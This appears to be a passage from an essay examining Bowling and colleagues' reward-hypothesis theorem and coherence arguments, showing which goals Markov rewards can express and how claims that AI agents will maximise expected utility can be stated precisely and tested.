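Their agent repeatedly receives an observation and then acts. An observation together with the action that follows it is a *transition*, and a history is a finite sequence of transitions. There are finitely many possible observations and actions. Bowling and colleagues then replace the vague parts of the hypothesis one at a time:

- A goal is a weak preference relation over lotteries of histories, including histories that the agent's surroundings could never produce.
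- One policy is at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, the lottery over histories that it leads to is always at least as good.
- Each transition t has a fixed reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value of everything that comes after it.
- The hypothesis holds for a goal if some rewards and discounts put policies in the same order as the goal does.

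Bowling and colleagues assume von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, which are enough to give a utility function over histories. The reward for each step can then be defined as the change in utility that the step brings. But this reward may depend on the whole past, so computing it could require remembering the full history. Bowling and colleagues wanted a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest transition, and for that they needed a fifth axiom.

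Write t·A for lottery A with transition t placed in front of it. The axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, requires the agent to be indifferent between these two lotteries, for every t, A and B:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

In terms of utilities, this means:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Delaying A and B by the same experience may shrink the difference in value between them but can never reverse it, and the delay must shrink every such difference by the same factor. Suppose dinner is worth 10, a snack is worth 4, and an hour's wait is worth nothing in itself but has a discount of 1/2. After the wait, dinner is worth 5 and the snack 2, so the gap falls from 6 to 3. A 2/3 chance of waiting for dinner and a 1/3 chance of a snack now is worth 14/3, the same as a 2/3 chance of waiting for a snack and a 1/3 chance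 of dinner now.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if expected utility represents them for some u with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h, where the empty history has a utility of 0. To get this formula from the axiom, let A be the history h and B the empty history. The rewards are unique except for their unit of measurement. The agent's preferences also determine the discounts, so nobody has to decide separately whether to add rewards up in full or to count later ones for less.

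### Goals that no such reward expresses

Suppose an agent will press two buttons, left (L) or right (R) each time, and its goal is to press a different one the second time. Give LR and RL a utility of 1, and LL and RR a utility of 0. Nothing here conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. But the fifth axiom requires:

- u(LR) − u(LL) = 1 = γ(L) × [u(R) − u(L)], so R on its own is worth more than L on its own.
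- u(RL) − u(RR) = 1 = γ(R) × [u(L) − u(R)], so L on its own is worth more than R on its own.

They can't both be true, so no Markov reward expresses this goal. This example is a small version of a counterexample from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which proved that in some environments there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

We can express the goal as a reward if we add a light that shows which button the agent pressed last. Pressing R while the light shows L is then a separate transition, and we can give it a reward of 1. The agent's goal is the same, but its observations now include a little of the past. Wentworth and Lorell's final states raised the same issue, since a state that records the past can make almost any behaviour look purposeful.

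Goals that constrain an average can violate other axioms, such as independence. Suppose a taxi has to earn as much as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy per trip on average. It can make trips of type A (£20, 10 units), B (£40, 15 units) or C (£10, 5 units). A is better than B, because B exceeds the limit. But if half the trips are of type C, combining them with B earns an average of £25 and uses exactly 10 units, while combining them with A earns only £15. The preference has reversed, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example that such constraints can also violate continuity.

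Goals that penalise risk are harder to classify. Suppose an agent scores a lottery by its average payoff minus three times its variance. It first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses 0 or 1. If it always picks the opposite of what it received, its total is 1, which scores 1. If it always picks 1, its total is 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Its best choice therefore depends on what it received. Bowling and colleagues attribute this problem to the fifth axiom and suggest keeping a record of what the agent received. A record would fix this choice, but the scoring rule also violates independence. If a sure 1 and an even chance of 1 or 2 are each mixed 50–50 with a sure 10, their scores become about −55.3 and −48.8, so the risky option now scores higher.

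A goal that satisfies all five axioms gives an agent complete preferences over lotteries of histories but can still leave two policies unranked. Suppose one policy earns 1, then −2, then 2, then −2 and so on, with no discounting, and another earns nothing. The first policy's total alternates between 1 and −1 forever, so there is no step after which one policy always does at least as well as the other. David Abel, one of Bowling's co-authors, has since described this way of comparing policies as "just one choice", in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026).

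### What others did with the result

Bowling and colleagues proved which goals can be expressed as rewards, not that all goals can, so anyone who disagrees with the reward hypothesis can point to the axiom they reject. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, pointed to completeness. A designer who writes down a reward has to put every pair of experiences on one scale, even pairs that seem impossible to compare, such as a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem and uses its axioms to describe how the goals of living things differ from a reward. It separates an organism's final goal, surviving long enough to replicate, from goals that serve that final goal, such as keeping a steady temperature.

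Researchers have also varied the axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) assumes only that the past doesn't affect how an agent ranks its possible futures. The multiplier can then be any positive number, so an experience may raise the stakes of what follows as well as lower them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which they wrote with Adam Oberman, also drops continuity. The reward then becomes a list of numbers, which the agent compares in order, using the second only to break ties in the first. In the paper's main example, any chance of a critically unsafe outcome is worse than none. An agent with this goal would choose a 10% risk and a reward of 1 over a 10.1% risk and a reward of a million, and no single number per transition can express this goal.

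A goal that violates an axiom may still be usable. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves that an optimal policy can exist even for preferences that can't be expressed as expected reward. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and finds several that can each express a task the others can't.

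### What a full statement has to fix

The same treatment works for claims about coherence. A careful statement has to settle ten things:

1. *The agent.* Name the system that makes the choices, the period they cover, and whether copies of a program count as one agent.
2. *Preference.* Say whether "prefers" refers to a disposition to choose, a judgement or the agent's own report.
3. *Domain.* Specify what the agent ranks, such as final states or whole histories, and which differences make two outcomes distinct.
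4. *Probabilities.* Say whether the agent knows the odds from the start or the theorem derives them from its choices.
5. *Axioms.* Separate the axioms that the argument assumes from those it derives, especially completeness.
6. *Choice rule.* Describe how the agent gets from its preferences to a series of actions, and which later choices it can foresee.
7. *Loss.* Identify the scale on which the agent can lose, and say whether its preferences force it to take the loss or merely permit it.
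8. *Exactness.* Say whether the agent never makes mistakes, or how large its mistakes can be.
9. *Conclusion.* Say whether the agent calculates expected utilities or only acts as if it did, and whether the claim identifies a utility function or only asserts that one exists.
10. *Bridging premises.* Give the reasons for thinking that a real system meets the conditions.

Bowling and colleagues are careful even about the first item. They prove their theorem for an agent with its own goals, then adapt it to a designer who has a goal in mind for the agent and may observe things that the agent can't. They need neither an account of loss nor evidence about real systems, because they make no claim about what any system will do.

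The sentence "an agent that is trying to achieve things and does not waste resources will maximise expected utility" is ambiguous in three places. "Trying to achieve things" doesn't specify what the agent ranks or whether it ranks everything. "Does not waste resources" doesn't specify which resources count, what they are for, or whether the agent could have foreseen the waste. "Will" could introduce either a logical consequence or a forecast. No single theorem covers all these readings, so the sentence needs to be split into several claims, each either provable or testable.

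### A claim about rules

> Suppose an agent faces a decision with finitely many states and finitely many pure rules, and may also choose between rules at random. Suppose also that it assigns a utility to every act in every state and averages these utilities when the odds are known. If no available rule is better than the agent's rule in one state and at least as good in all the others, then there are positive probabilities for the states that give the agent's rule the highest expected utility.

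This is the complete class theorem for the finite case. If an agent's rule isn't best for any positive probabilities, some available rule dominates it. A designer who accepts the utilities can ignore all such rules when looking for a good one.

The claim assumes that the agent averages utilities over known odds, so we can't infer from it that avoiding losses made the agent do so. We also can't infer that the agent holds the probabilities in question, or that the same probabilities would explain its next decision.

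The word "resources" no longer appears, because the theorem measures losses only in utility. A program that leaves the lights on all night in an empty warehouse follows a dominated rule only if it could have used the electricity or the money for something it values. The theorem also doesn't limit what the agent values. A program that assigns utility 1 to being switched off and 0 to everything else can satisfy every condition, so the claim doesn't imply that an agent will protect itself or gather resources.

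### A claim about final states

> Suppose an agent sees the whole state of a world with finitely many states, every action has a deterministic result, and the agent's choices depend only on the time and the current state. Then its policy is optimal for some assignment of values, not all equal, to the states at a fixed final time if and only if its inconsistent choices do not link all the final states together.

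This is Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. If an agent's inconsistent choices link all the final states, we may infer that it isn't steering towards any of them in particular, whatever it says about its aims.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence. Suppose a traveller wanders inconsistently among 99 cities but never ends up in Sacramento. This policy is optimal for someone who values Sacramento at 0 and every other city at 1, so it passes, even though the traveller may have no aim.

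The claim also doesn't rule out waste. Suppose each ride between San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley costs $50, staying put is free, and a final state includes both the city and the money left over. Always moving on to the next city is then the best policy for a traveller who wants to finish as poor as possible. To rule it out, we have to add that the traveller would always rather have more money in the same city. At the last step, the traveller's choices imply:

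- San Francisco with $1,000 is worth no more than San Jose with $950.
- San Jose with $950 is worth no more than Berkeley with $900.
- Berkeley with $900 is worth no more than San Francisco with $850.

So San Francisco is worth no more with $1,000 than with $850, which contradicts the added premise. This premise about money excludes the wasteful policy, and it doesn't come from the theorem.

Some systems store an estimate of each state's value and choose the option with the highest estimate. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes checking these estimates directly. In its example, a player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it, and only the final number counts. From 23, the four possible moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. So the estimate for having 23 after five turns should equal the highest estimate for any of those four numbers after six turns.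 The essay concludes that a system whose estimates break such equations doesn't maximise utility over any end state.

That conclusion is too strong. If we add 1 to every estimate for the sixth turn, the equation fails, but the player still makes the same moves because the estimates for all four options rise by the same amount. Failed equations are a good reason to look for bad choices, but they don't prove that the system makes any.

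Failing the test also doesn't show that an agent has no long-term aims. A reader of the essay described Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour at every step. His choices may look inconsistent to someone who judges them only by his final bank balance.

### A prediction about trained systems

> As developers train a particular family of AI agents to complete longer tasks, the agents will follow dominated strategies in a smaller share of their runs on kinds of task they did not meet in training. Whether a strategy is dominated is judged by a measure of success that the testers chose beforehand.

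This is a forecast, and it could be false. It is bolder than the claim in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which is only that there appears to be "non-zero pressure" towards coherence on systems that are already somewhat goal-directed. Such pressure could be real but too weak to notice. AI Impacts adds that, without outside intervention, incoherence will change a system only if, roughly, the system can detect the problem, stands to lose enough to make it a priority, and is motivated by that possible loss to become coherent. Anyone making the forecast should also state how large a fall they expect, such as from 20% of runs to under 10%, so that it can be properly tested.

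The testers have to choose the measure of success beforehand because otherwise they could explain away any waste as something the agent wanted. *What do people mean when they say that something will become more*..., a LessWrong discussion about utility maximisers, makes this objection to measuring irrationality by lost resources. The person who started it suggests looking instead for preferences that stay the same over time and survive small, irrelevant changes in the situation. However, a preference can stay the same while the choices it leads to change. One reader replied that he tended to pick whichever of the cherries, plums and oranges in his fruit bowl he hadn't eaten lately, which is a stable preference for variety.

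A test might tell a purchasing agent to get 100 chairs of a certain model by Friday for as little money as possible. Suppose the agent orders them for $5,000, cancels for a fee of $200, and reorders them at the same price. It could have had the same chairs on the same day for $200 less. If it cancelled because another seller had advertised a lower price and then withdrawn the offer, the loss shouldn't count, since the agent couldn't have foreseen it. The testers should repeat the task with reworded instructions and with the sellers in a different order, because the order of the options strongly affected some language models' answers to questionnaires.

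If the share of wasteful runs falls as predicted, we can infer that training, or something that came with it, reduced waste on tasks like these. This would not show that the agents have become expected-utility maximisers, because an agent with preferential gaps could also get a perfect score by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down, as Thornley proposes. So could the resolute program that averages expected and worst payoffs. To distinguish these agents from a maximiser, the testers would have to fit a utility function to some of an agent's choices and use it to predict others, including choices between gambles. They would also have to check whether a small improvement to one option settles the choices on which the agent seems undecided.

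We also can't infer that the agents *want* cheap chairs, because the test measures how well an agent pursues a goal that somebody gave it. An agent with other aims might waste money by the testers' standards but not by its own. If the share of wasteful runs doesn't fall, the forecast is wrong, but both theorems are still true.

### How short an honest summary can be

Most people who mention coherence theorems have room for a sentence or two, not ten items. Two sentences are enough for the version based on Wald's theorem:

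> Suppose an agent already treats known odds as expected utility theory requires. If no available plan would serve it better than the one it chooses in some circumstances and at least as well in all others, then it acts as if it assigned probabilities to those circumstances and maximised expected utility. Whether AI systems will be like this, and what they will want, depends on how people build and train them.

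This leaves out the assumptions that there are finitely many states and that the agent can choose at random. Both matter to the proof, but most readers would grant that an agent can toss a coin, and neither assumes much of the conclusion.

The other premises have to stay, because the summary becomes false or misleading without them:

- Without "already treats known odds as expected utility requires", the resolute program would be a counterexample. The phrase covers all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so a writer whose readers won't know that should add "and so can compare every pair of options".
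- If we replaced "plan" with "choice", the maximin farmer, whose two choices fit no single prior, would be a counterexample.
- Without "acts as if", readers might expect to find the probabilities and utilities stored somewhere inside the agent.
- Without the second sentence, readers might take a conditional statement for a forecast about AI.
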